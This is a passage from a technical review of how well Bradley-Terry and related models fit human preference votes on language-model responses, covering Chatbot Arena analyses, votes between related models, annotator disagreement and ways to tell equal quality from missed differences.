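For language-model responses, the most direct test of transitivity would have people repeatedly judge all three pairs in a set of three responses to the same prompt. None of the human-preference studies discussed so far reports such a test. The summary comparisons with 22 votes per pair come closest, but no number of votes on a single pair can show whether choices are transitive.

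Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, studied triples of language models instead of triples of responses. They used 244,978 human comparisons of 57 models from Chatbot Arena, and 2,858 comparisons of 11 models from SLAM, a smaller, more controlled evaluation. They selected triples in which one model won most of its comparisons with a second, and the second won most of its comparisons with a third. The Bradley-Terry ranking kept the models in that order in 77% of these triples from Chatbot Arena and 57% of those from SLAM.

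These percentages don't show how many of the mismatches reflect real cycles. In SLAM, each pair of models had about 52 comparisons on average, so a model that wins 55% of them may be no better than its opponent. Daynauth and colleagues report that the inconsistencies were not statistically significant by Kendall and Babington Smith's 1940 test. The test is based on the number of cycles, so it can miss violations that leave the count low. Each majority also combines many prompts and voters, so the models could be ranked consistently even if responses to a single prompt often form cycles.

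## Does one score per model fit the votes in Chatbot Arena?

A single score per model nearly reproduces the votes in Chatbot Arena, but two 2026 studies found departures too large to be due to chance. The clearest departures involve closely related models. When voters compare two versions of the same model, the better version wins more often than the scores predict.

### From votes to a leaderboard

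In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describe their platform, where visitors compare responses from two models that stay anonymous until the vote. Visitors can pick a response, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until they prefer one model. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. The total had passed 3 million by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out in 2025.

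Many votes have no winner. Of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 18.7% were ties and 17.0% marked both responses as bad. Dropping these votes leaves about 64% of the data.

Chiang and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry score to each model by maximum likelihood. The platform shows evenly matched pairs more often because their order is harder to settle. To correct for this, they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, which gives the scores that would fit best if every pair appeared equally often.

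Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model may be wrong, and they calculate their confidence intervals with a method that remains valid in large samples even if it is. In that case, the intervals describe the best-fitting scores, which may not predict the votes well. A narrow interval on the leaderboard is therefore not evidence that a latent quality scale exists.

### Xing's test on 32 models

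Xing tested the scale on a public set of 57,477 votes between 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes), kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and then kept the largest group of models linked by these pairs. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The scale has 31 free scores for the 32 models, which leaves 43 degrees of freedom for testing whether it fits the 74 pairs' log-odds.

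The test splits the log-odds $\ell_{ij}$ for each pair into a part that scores can represent and a remainder:

$$\ell_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}.$$

Xing chose the scores $r$ that minimize the squared remainders, weighting each pair by its share of the votes. The remainder $c$ is the cyclic part. In the running example, with rates of 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 65% for A over C, the log-odds around the loop add up to 0.63 instead of zero. If each pair has the same number of votes, each remainder is 0.21 in size. The score gaps are then 0.64 between A and B, 0.19 between B and C, and 0.83 between A and C, which is the sum of the other two. The cyclic part accounts for 11% of the sum of the squared log-odds, even though the majority choices still form a ranking. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each 70% of the time, the cyclic part would account for the entire sum.

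Chance alone produces some cyclic part, so Xing estimated how much to expect by simulating 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley-Terry rates, with the real number of votes for each pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in one simulation in twenty. It was 4.2% in the real votes, a level reached in fewer than one simulation in a hundred (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave nearly the same result.

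The test works in log-odds and so assumes the logistic curve, although Xing describes the result as a rejection of every possible score. Scores with another link function could also leave a cyclic part. The choice of link function probably explains little here, because the most lopsided pair had a preference rate of about 86%, and the logistic and cumulative normal curves are close up to that rate.

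The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and Xing roughly estimates that only 0.0013 bits remain after subtracting the part due to chance. For a pair near 50%, that remaining loss is equivalent to a predicted rate that is off by about 2 percentage points.

The result also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant when pairs with fewer comparisons were included. No single triple of models showed a significant departure, given the number of triples. Xing noted that the triples with the largest departures involved closely related versions, including two releases of GPT-4, but did not claim that this pattern was significant.

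### Votes between related models

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, set out to test related models specifically. They expected voters to compare near-copies on the few details that differ, which should make the better one easier to pick, as in the older experiments on similar options. Before using any votes, they classified each pair of models as versions of one model (such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4), sizes within one generation (such as Llama 3 8B and 70B), other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They then added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

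$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{1-P(A \text{ over } B)} = k\,(s_A - s_B).$$

The multiplier $k$ is 1 for unrelated pairs and has a separate value for each other type of pair. A $k$ above 1 means votes are more lopsided than the score gap implies. With $k = 1.37$, a predicted rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

Their main data set has 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 50 decisive votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs.

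| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | Slope of direct on indirect log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.28 |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (by definition) | | 0.99 |

The multiplier is larger for more closely related models. The intervals account for some pairs coming from the same model family, which matters because the 17 version pairs come from only 12 families.

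The last column of the table comes from a check that doesn't require fitting the multipliers. For each pair of models A and B with at least three opponents in common, Bakshi and colleagues calculated the log-odds of A over B directly, using only votes between the two, and indirectly, using only their votes against shared opponents. If A beats a shared opponent C 70% of the time and B beats C 60%, the product rule implies log-odds of 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 for A over B, or a rate of 61%. They averaged the implied log-odds over all shared opponents and plotted the direct values against these averages. No vote counts towards both values, so the comparison isn't circular.

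Under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope should be 1. For unrelated pairs it was 0.99, so the product rule holds well for them on average, although deviations in opposite directions could cancel out. Related pairs had steeper slopes. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same opponents imply only 60.3%. The 64.7% figure has a sampling error of about half a percentage point.

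Regression dilution can't explain slopes above 1, because random error in the indirect values would flatten the slopes. Related models tend to have closer scores, and among unrelated pairs the slope is slightly higher where scores are close. But when Bakshi and colleagues gave unrelated pairs the same mix of score gaps as related pairs, the slopes were still only 0.98 to 1.00.

Timing might also create a false effect. The platform samples new models heavily after launch, often against their predecessors. Bakshi and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* as evidence of uneven sampling. If voters' standards drift, votes from different weeks may not be comparable. The multipliers changed little when every model had a separate score each week, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

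### Ties hide part of the effect

Related models also tie more often. Ties made up 44% of votes between versions of the same model and 43% between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When voters do choose a winner between related models, they agree on it more than the scores predict.

To separate these tendencies, Bakshi and colleagues used a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970. With $d = k(s_A - s_B)$, the probabilities of the three outcomes are in the proportions

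$$P(A \text{ wins}) : P(B \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) = e^{d/2} : e^{-d/2} : \nu .$$

A larger $\nu$ produces more ties but doesn't change either model's odds of winning when there is no tie. The next table shows how the multipliers depend on the treatment of ties.

| Treatment of ties | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Davidson's model, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
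| Davidson's model, every kind of tie | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Half a win for each model | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |

All the multipliers stay above 1, but the one for versions is sensitive to how ties are treated. Counting ties as half wins, as the leaderboard does, gives the smallest values because it pulls preference rates towards 50%, especially for pairs that tie often. If the better model wins 65% of the decisive votes, its preference rate under this method is 60% when 35% of votes are ties, but 58% when 44% are. This effect might also explain why Xing's result weakened when ties were counted as half wins.

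### Testing the pattern on newer models

Bakshi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 newer models. The multipliers were 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from the same lab. These results agree with the earlier ones but add little precision, because there were only a thirteenth as many votes. Together the multipliers differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but no single relation gives a clear result. With the stricter minimum of 50 votes per pair, the interval for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37.

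The 2025 release includes the text of the responses, so similarity can be measured directly. Votes between two models were more lopsided when their responses were more alike in wording, and the multiplier rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity. Once the analysis included wording, the family labels added almost no information. In a smaller release from 2024, similar formatting predicted lopsided votes better than similar wording did, and the labels still added information. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor in both releases. Surface resemblance therefore seems to partly explain why votes between related models are lopsided, but how much it explains differs between the two releases.

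In a stricter test, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers from the 2024 votes and kept them fixed. They then scored the 2025 models using only votes between unrelated models, and used those scores and the multipliers to predict the votes between related models. The correction improved the predicted win odds by a tiny amount, but the interval included both a larger gain and a loss. They had committed to the test's design before running it, but had already analysed the 2025 votes, so the test wasn't a fully independent confirmation.

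The frozen multipliers overcorrected. On the 2025 votes between related models, the best single multiplier was 1.11, but the frozen ones ranged from 1.12 for the same lab to 1.41 for versions. To check whether regression dilution was the cause, the researchers estimated the random error in the new scores by resampling the votes and refitting the scores 100 times. The score gaps had a reliability of 0.99, and at least 0.96 with only a quarter of the votes, so dilution could change a multiplier by about 0.01 at most. The overcorrection may come partly from estimating scores and multipliers together and partly from changes between the data sets, but neither explanation was statistically established. When the researchers resampled whole labs, the interval around 1.11 ran from 0.89 to 1.28, so the effect may not recur with models from other labs.

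### Do more flexible models predict the votes better?

A model can allow for related pairs without using any family labels. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, dropped the Case V assumptions of the Thurstone model, so that perceived quality can vary more for some models than for others and can vary together for two models. They replaced the score gap with

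$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ii} + \sigma_{jj} - 2\sigma_{ij}}},$$

where $\mu$ is a model's score, $\sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of its perceived quality and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the covariance between two models. If voters who overrate one model tend to overrate the other as well, the covariance is high. The denominator is then small, and the better model wins more often for the same difference in scores.

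With 129 models, there are 8,385 variances and covariances. Ameli and colleagues approximated them with four numbers per model, which added 516 parameters to the 129 scores. They also let the frequency of ties depend on which models a voter was comparing, with up to 20 more parameters per model.

They fitted 30 versions of their framework to nearly 1.4 million votes. The extra parameters usually improved the fit to those votes, but the results on a held-out tenth were mixed. In the Bradley-Terry version that counts ties as half wins, adding covariances cut the typical error in predicted wins per pair from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting. On held-out votes, the error fell only from 27.4 to 27.1, and a second measure of error got worse. Extra parameters for ties gave a clearer benefit. Starting from Rao and Kupper's model, adding ten tie parameters per chatbot cut the held-out error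 for ties from 67.4 to 32.1. With 20 per chatbot, the error rose to 66.4, evidently because the larger model had fitted chance patterns.

Bakshi and colleagues compared this covariance model with their own corrections, a model that permits cycles, and a model with a separate multiplier for each pair. They tested the models on votes left out of the fitting, first a random fifth of the votes, then all the votes on a fifth of the pairs, and finally the votes from a later period. They scored each model by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. A plain Bradley-Terry model with ties had an average loss of about 1.05 per vote.

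On random held-out votes from the 2024 data, a six-parameter correction for family relations reduced the loss by 0.00096 overall and by 0.0066 on votes between related models. The flexible models, with hundreds of parameters, reduced it by at most 0.0002 overall and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs absent from their training data. These models have to learn which pairs are unusual from the votes alone. When Bakshi and colleagues also gave the covariance model the family labels, it matched their six-parameter correction on the 2024 votes.

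Predicting that relatives tie more often produced 0.00091 of the small correction's 0.00096 gain. For votes between relatives that had a winner, plain scores predicted log-odds about 9% too close to zero, and the multipliers alone roughly halved that error. The error is smaller than most of the estimated multipliers would suggest, presumably because plain scores adjust partly to votes between relatives and because most related pairs share only a lab. At the typical score gap between relatives, a 9% error shifts the predicted rate by only about one percentage point.

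The correction hardly affects the leaderboard because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points, which changes the expected win rate against an equal opponent by about one percentage point. No two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. In the 2025 data, a correction based on the similarity of responses moved some models by up to 21 points.

The error matters more to a lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations that assume the fitted multipliers are correct, estimates of the new version's win rate against the old one from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, no matter how many votes there were. About 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate that rate with a typical error of 3 points.

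### Why might relatives produce lopsided votes?

One explanation is correlated noise. In Thurstone's model, if perceived quality varies equally for all models and the variation in two relatives has correlation $\rho$, the multiplier is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the correlation between unrelated models. If $\rho_0$ is zero, the estimates of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 imply correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. A voter who happens to dislike long lists, say, will mark down both versions of a model that writes them, which leaves the comparison to depend on what differs.

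Pairwise votes alone can't confirm this account. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis, 2025) proves that the correlations can't be learned from pairwise choices but can be learned from choices of the best of three. If the noise is correlated, adding a near-copy of A to a choice between A and B should take votes mainly from A.

Bakshi and colleagues tried this with four language models as judges instead of people. Adding a near-copy raised the log-odds of the outsider over the original by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16) compared with adding an unrelated response of similar strength. When they compared choices only within the same prompt, the shift fell to 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09), although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Much of the pooled shift may therefore reflect differences between prompts.

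They also examined ratings by 1,396 people, each of whom saw up to four responses to the same prompt. After adjusting for each model's average, ratings of two versions of the same model had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Correlated noise could explain this, but so could raters' stable tastes for something both versions share.

Differences between voters could produce lopsided votes even if each voter followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose A is a terse model, A′ is an improved version of it, and B is chatty. Every voter prefers A′ to A with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. Half the voters like terse responses and prefer A to B with log-odds of 3, while the other half like chatty responses and have log-odds of −3. Overall, A and B each win half their votes against each other. The improvement raises the log-odds for A′ over B to 4 in the first group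 and −2 in the second, so A′ beats B 98% of the time in one and 12% in the other, or 55% on average. Since A ties with B, one score per model would predict that A′ also beats A 55% of the time, but it does so 73% of the time. The taste for terse or chatty responses strongly affects votes between either model and B, but has no effect on votes between A′ and A.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that voters can also differ in ways that pairwise votes don't reveal. In one hypothetical population, 60% of users rank six models from A to F and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second, users are spread evenly over ten rankings. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair. Under the product rule, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. Bradley-Terry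 scores therefore can't reproduce either population's rates, even though each user has a fixed ranking. The top three models, A to C, include every user's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of users rank lowest.

Differences between prompts can have the same effect. If half the prompts in the terse-and-chatty example favour one kind of response and half favour the other, the rates are the same even if all voters agree. Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tend to be strong and weak on the same topics. But when they gave each model separate scores for 20 topics in the 2025 data, the multipliers rose instead of disappearing, to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. Broad topics are therefore not the cause, though differences between prompts within a topic could be. Different visitors to Arena rarely judge the same pair of responses to the same prompt,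 so the effects of prompts, voters and noise can't be separated using the votes.

Xing considers the cyclic part consistent with limited attention, which would make subtle differences harder to detect, but notes that combining votes across prompts and voters could also produce it. Limited attention alone would make votes between near-copies less lopsided, but Bakshi and colleagues found the opposite among decisive votes. Limited attention may still help explain why near-copies tie so often.

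### From models to single responses

One score per response can fit the votes even when one score per model doesn't. In the version of the example with differing prompts, preferences between responses to the same prompt fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the misfit appears only when the prompts are combined. A reward model scores a response given its prompt, so it could represent these preferences perfectly.

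One score per model can also fit the combined votes when no set of scores fits the votes on any single prompt. Suppose that on half the prompts, model A's responses beat B's, B's beat C's and C's beat A's, each 70% of the time, and that on the other half the cycle runs in the opposite direction. Every pair of models then splits the combined votes evenly, so three equal scores fit them exactly.

Reward models often learn from pairs in which one language model wrote both responses to a prompt. If similarity makes votes more lopsided within a prompt as well, a single Bradley-Terry curve would be too shallow for these pairs. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on the summary comparisons that OpenAI collected in 2020. They analysed 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 posts and estimated a separate quality for each summary, so that differences in quality among one writer's summaries wouldn't be mistaken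 for a larger multiplier. The baseline was a comparison between a human's summary and a model's.

For two summaries from the same model, the multiplier was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24). It was only 1.02 (0.94 to 1.08) in the training split and 1.08 (0.93 to 1.18) in the validation splits. Three other results count against similarity as the cause. Votes were less lopsided when the summaries were closer in meaning. Annotators reported less confidence on same-model pairs than expected from the estimated quality gap. And with a more precise numerical approximation, pairs from two different model families had a multiplier of 1.15, almost the same as the 1.16 for same-model pairs. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive, so the effect of similarity on votes between single responses remains unknown.

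## Does a near-even split mean that two responses are equally good?

A near-even split can have several causes, and equal quality is only one of them. Suppose 100 annotators compare two explanations of why the sky is blue, and 50 choose each. The explanations may be equally good, with each choice depending on the annotator's passing mood. The annotators may have opposite standards, with 50 always preferring a short answer and 50 always preferring a detailed one. One explanation may contain a serious physics error that hardly anyone notices. Or the annotators may have guessed without reading.

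If these are the only votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives the two explanations equal scores in all four cases. That is a fair summary only if the explanations are equally good. In the other three cases, a developer would want to adapt answers to the reader, check facts more carefully or discard careless votes, depending on the case.

### What one choice per annotator leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a single forced choice from each annotator reveals. They count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and describe each pair with three numbers:

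- $\mu$ is the average choice, which is 0 at an even split and 0.4 at a preference rate of 70%.
- $\tau$ measures persistent disagreement. It is the variance, across annotators, of the average each would reach if they judged the pair many times. It is 0 if everyone wavers alike, and 1 if half would always choose A and half would always choose B.
- $\alpha$ is the share of judgements in which the annotator has no preference and flips a coin because the form requires an answer.

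The choices determine $\mu$ but not the other two numbers, which can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2 .$$

At an even split, $\alpha$ and $\tau$ can take any values that add up to no more than 1. Everyone may be wavering, the group may be permanently divided, or every vote may be a hidden tie. More votes of the same kind would measure the 50% more precisely but would not help distinguish these explanations. An even split allows the widest range of values for $\alpha$ and $\tau$. At a rate of 90%, for example, $\tau$ can be at most 0.36 and $\alpha$ at most 0.2.

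Knowing $\tau$ and $\alpha$ would not separate all four causes. An annotator might waver or choose at random after missing an error, when guessing, or when the responses seem equally good.

### How often do annotators want different things?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with the five-point ratings discussed earlier, and the researchers counted the higher-rated response as the preferred one. They also restored pairs that the published version of HelpSteer2 had left out because of high disagreement.

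"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts preferences as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

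The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 such pairs in each collection. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each to check their agreement, which was moderate. A pair could have several causes. The table shows how often the main causes appeared.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
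| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators. They also labelled only pairs with disagreement, and the responses in other pairs may differ in length or format just as often.

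They then trained reward models on each collection and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each. For one model, trained to predict average ratings in HelpSteer2, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when their preferences diverged, and 0.86 when most called a tie. Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps for diverging preferences as similar to those for agreed ones, but in this model the gap for diverging preferences is about halfway between the gaps for agreed preferences and ties.

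A second test gives clearer evidence. The researchers checked whether a small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the ordinary reward models, including two large published ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that also predicted how much ratings of a response would vary scored as high as 0.65.

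However, a wide score gap on a disputed pair isn't necessarily an error. If each of four annotators has a 75% chance of choosing A, they won't all agree on 68% of such pairs, yet the correct gap is 1.1 log-odds units. The gap should be zero only for an even split, and the diverging pairs also include three-to-one votes. The tests therefore show that a score gap is a poor guide to whether people agreed, but not that the gaps are wrong.

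Many developers train on the majority's choice, which treats a three-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead uses the share of annotators who chose each response, in four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. This share distinguishes an even vote from a unanimous one, but it doesn't show what caused an even vote.

### Three consistent people and a majority cycle

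When annotators have conflicting standards, the fitted scores can also be equal even though no pair splits evenly. Suppose three annotators compare three explanations of why the sky is blue. A is the most accurate, B the clearest and C the shortest.

| Annotator | Cares most about | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | accuracy | A, B, C |
| Ben | clarity | B, C, A |
| Chloe | brevity | C, A, B |

Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a fixed ranking and would choose the same way every time. Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Chloe prefer C to A. The majority choices therefore form a cycle, with a two-thirds majority for each pair. The academic in the earlier example produced the same rates by changing her ranking from day to day.

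As with the earlier 70% cycle, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and wrongly predicts a 50% rate for every pair. If three more annotators joined with the rankings C, B, A; A, C, B; and B, A, C, every pair would split three votes to three, even though none of the six people would consider any two explanations equally good.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the fitted model. In the example above, it is the annotator's identity. It can also be the momentary noise in the Thurstone model, or the instructions annotators were given. Anthropic's data combine comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response with comparisons in which they chose the less harmful one, and a model trained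 on both may not have the instruction as an input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one Bradley-Terry score per item to such choices ranks the items by their average win rate against the alternatives. Voting theorists call this the Borda count:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \text{ over } b),$$

where $n$ is the number of items and an item counts as winning half the time against itself. The result follows from a property of the fit described earlier, that each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, an item with a higher score has more expected wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

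Two responses that split the votes evenly can therefore get very different scores. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them B, C, A. A and B split the votes evenly, and so do A and C, but everyone prefers B to C. The average win rate against the other two responses is 75% for B, 50% for A and 25% for C, so the fit scores B above A and predicts that B will beat A 68% of the time. If 60% of annotators held the first ranking, a majority would prefer A to each of the others, but B would still get the highest score, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%.

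The theorem assumes every pair is equally common in the data. If nobody in the half-and-half example compared B with C, the remaining two pairs would split evenly and all three responses would get the same score. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If those who rank A first claimed to prefer C to B, every pair would split evenly and B would lose its lead.

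When people have opposed standards, an even vote also doesn't mean that the two options do equal good. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The votes don't record how much the information matters to each student. If the two groups were the same size, and leaving out the grant helped each high-income student by 1 point but hurt each low-income student by 10, the vote would be even, but students would be 4.5 points worse off on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical ratings by least squares would recover the average benefit. With real annotators, this would work only if a point meant the same thing to everyone.

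### When annotators miss a real difference

An error in a fluent paragraph can make a response much worse and still go unnoticed. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in quality from comparisons where the difference is hidden. The formula from the tilted-bar experiment, in which the log-odds equal $\eta + \beta\Delta$, covers both cases. For written responses, $\Delta$ is the quality gap that a careful judge would find, $\beta$ is how much attention the actual judge gives that gap, and the default $\eta$ could be a habit of choosing the response with tidier formatting. Attention can differ between pairs as well as between people, because a missing paragraph is easier to spot than a subtle error.

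The formula comes from the economics of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information. In the standard version, $\beta$ is one divided by that cost, so doubling the cost halves the effect of the quality gap. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description of annotation and doesn't claim that the theory implies it in general.

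The next table shows three comparisons that would produce the same votes.

| Comparison | Gap | Attention | Default | Log-odds | Rate for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap, full attention | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Large gap, little attention | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Large gap, but the worse response is more polished | 2 | 1 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 55% |

With full attention and no default, the better response in the second comparison would win 88% of the time. The votes aren't enough to determine this figure. Without a default, the predicted rates depend only on the product of attention and the quality gap, so multiplying the gap by ten and dividing attention by ten leaves them all unchanged.

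Xing proves more generally that, for any number of items, any set of scores and any attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces all the observed rates exactly. Even without defaults, the scores only need to rank the majority's choice higher in each pair to fit the rates. If each pair can have its own attention level, the earlier rates of 70% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 77.8% for A over C fit scores of 3, 2 and 1, but also 100, 2 and 1. A larger reward model or more votes of the same kind would not resolve this ambiguity.

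This result depends on letting attention vary freely between pairs, which can produce a wrong ranking. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the level of attention changes only the unit of the scale, and the order of the scores is still correct.

The information each vote carries about the quality gap also falls roughly with the square of attention. At a gap of 2 with full attention, a majority of three independent votes picks the better response 96% of the time. With a tenth of the attention, it takes about 270 votes to reach 95%. From those votes, we could tell which response people tend to choose, but not whether the gap is small or low attention is hiding a larger one.

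Guessing is the extreme case in which both attention and the default are zero. The votes on one pair look the same whether annotators guessed or tried and failed to find the difference. But someone who guesses will also do badly on easy pairs, whereas even careful annotators can miss a hidden error.

### Which extra data could separate the causes?

Three of the possible remedies should give different results depending on the cause of an even split.

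| Cause | Same person judges again | Ties allowed | Experts review the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | often switches | many ties | ties or another even split |
| Opposed standards | usually repeats the choice | few ties | may split in the same way |
| Missed difference | often switches | many ties | one clear winner |
| Guessing | often switches | depends on habit | depends on the pair |

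Having the same people judge a pair twice can show how much of their disagreement is persistent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that $\tau$ is twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier choice. If two people disagree 50% of the time but individuals reverse themselves only 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.6. That would fit two equal-sized groups with opposite preferences, whose members choose their favourite 89% of the time. With 100 people judging the pair twice, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.08.

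The calculation assumes that the second judgement is independent of the first. Someone who remembers their earlier answer will repeat it and appear to have a firmer preference than they do. Stable disagreement can also have causes other than conflicting standards. If half the annotators always spot an error and the other half always miss it because the prose around it is polished, $\tau$ will be 1. The same happens if half always choose the response on the left and the order never changes, though swapping the order for the second judgement would expose this habit.

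If analysts know which annotator made each choice, they can look for patterns across pairs. An annotator who nearly always picks the shorter response is probably applying a consistent standard, while one who often disagrees with everyone else on easy pairs is probably guessing. HelpSteer2's annotators judged about 75 examples each on average. On 75 easy pairs, someone guessing would usually match the consensus between 39% and 61% of the time, which is easy to distinguish from a careful annotator who matches it 90% of the time. Annotator identities are therefore most useful for detecting guessing, but they don't help analysts find an error that everyone missed.

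*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), reports that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mix of preferences among annotators, so researchers need rankings of at least three responses. For example, every pair splits evenly if annotators are divided equally among all six rankings of A, B and C, and also if half rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because a third of annotators put B first in the first case and none do in the second. But people who order the responses at random also produce all six rankings equally often, so one ranking per person doesn't rule out guessing.

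**Tie options.** Allowing ties reveals how often annotators have no preference, which is $\alpha$ in Saravanan and colleagues' model. In their simulations, reliably distinguishing noise, persistent disagreement and hidden ties required both repeats and ties. The annotation form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has one label for responses that are equally good and another for pairs in which both are bad or the annotator can't judge. Separate labels for "both bad" and "can't judge" would be more informative. Even then, an annotator who overlooks an error will report a tie, so ties can't separate equal quality from a missed difference.

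People usually decide faster when their preference is stronger, so slow choices in an even split suggest that raters found the two responses close, while fast choices suggest that they applied opposed standards or guessed. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add information to choices when preferences are strong, which would help when raters apply opposed standards. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that using choices and response times together worked better than using choices alone on image-preference benchmarks.

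Xing argues that response times could separate a near-tie from a large difference that annotators failed to resolve. That depends on why they failed. *Preference Learning with Response Time* draws on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then chooses. A hasty annotator has a low threshold and answers quickly, so the haste would show in the response times. An annotator who can't see an error in one response gathers evidence as slowly as if the two were nearly equal, so the choices and times are the same as for a near-tie.

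**Expert review** is the most direct check for a missed difference. If reviewers with more time or knowledge agree on a winner, the responses probably weren't equal, unless the reviewers share a standard that other people don't. But experts disagree too. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, in which two screened experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair, and found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs.

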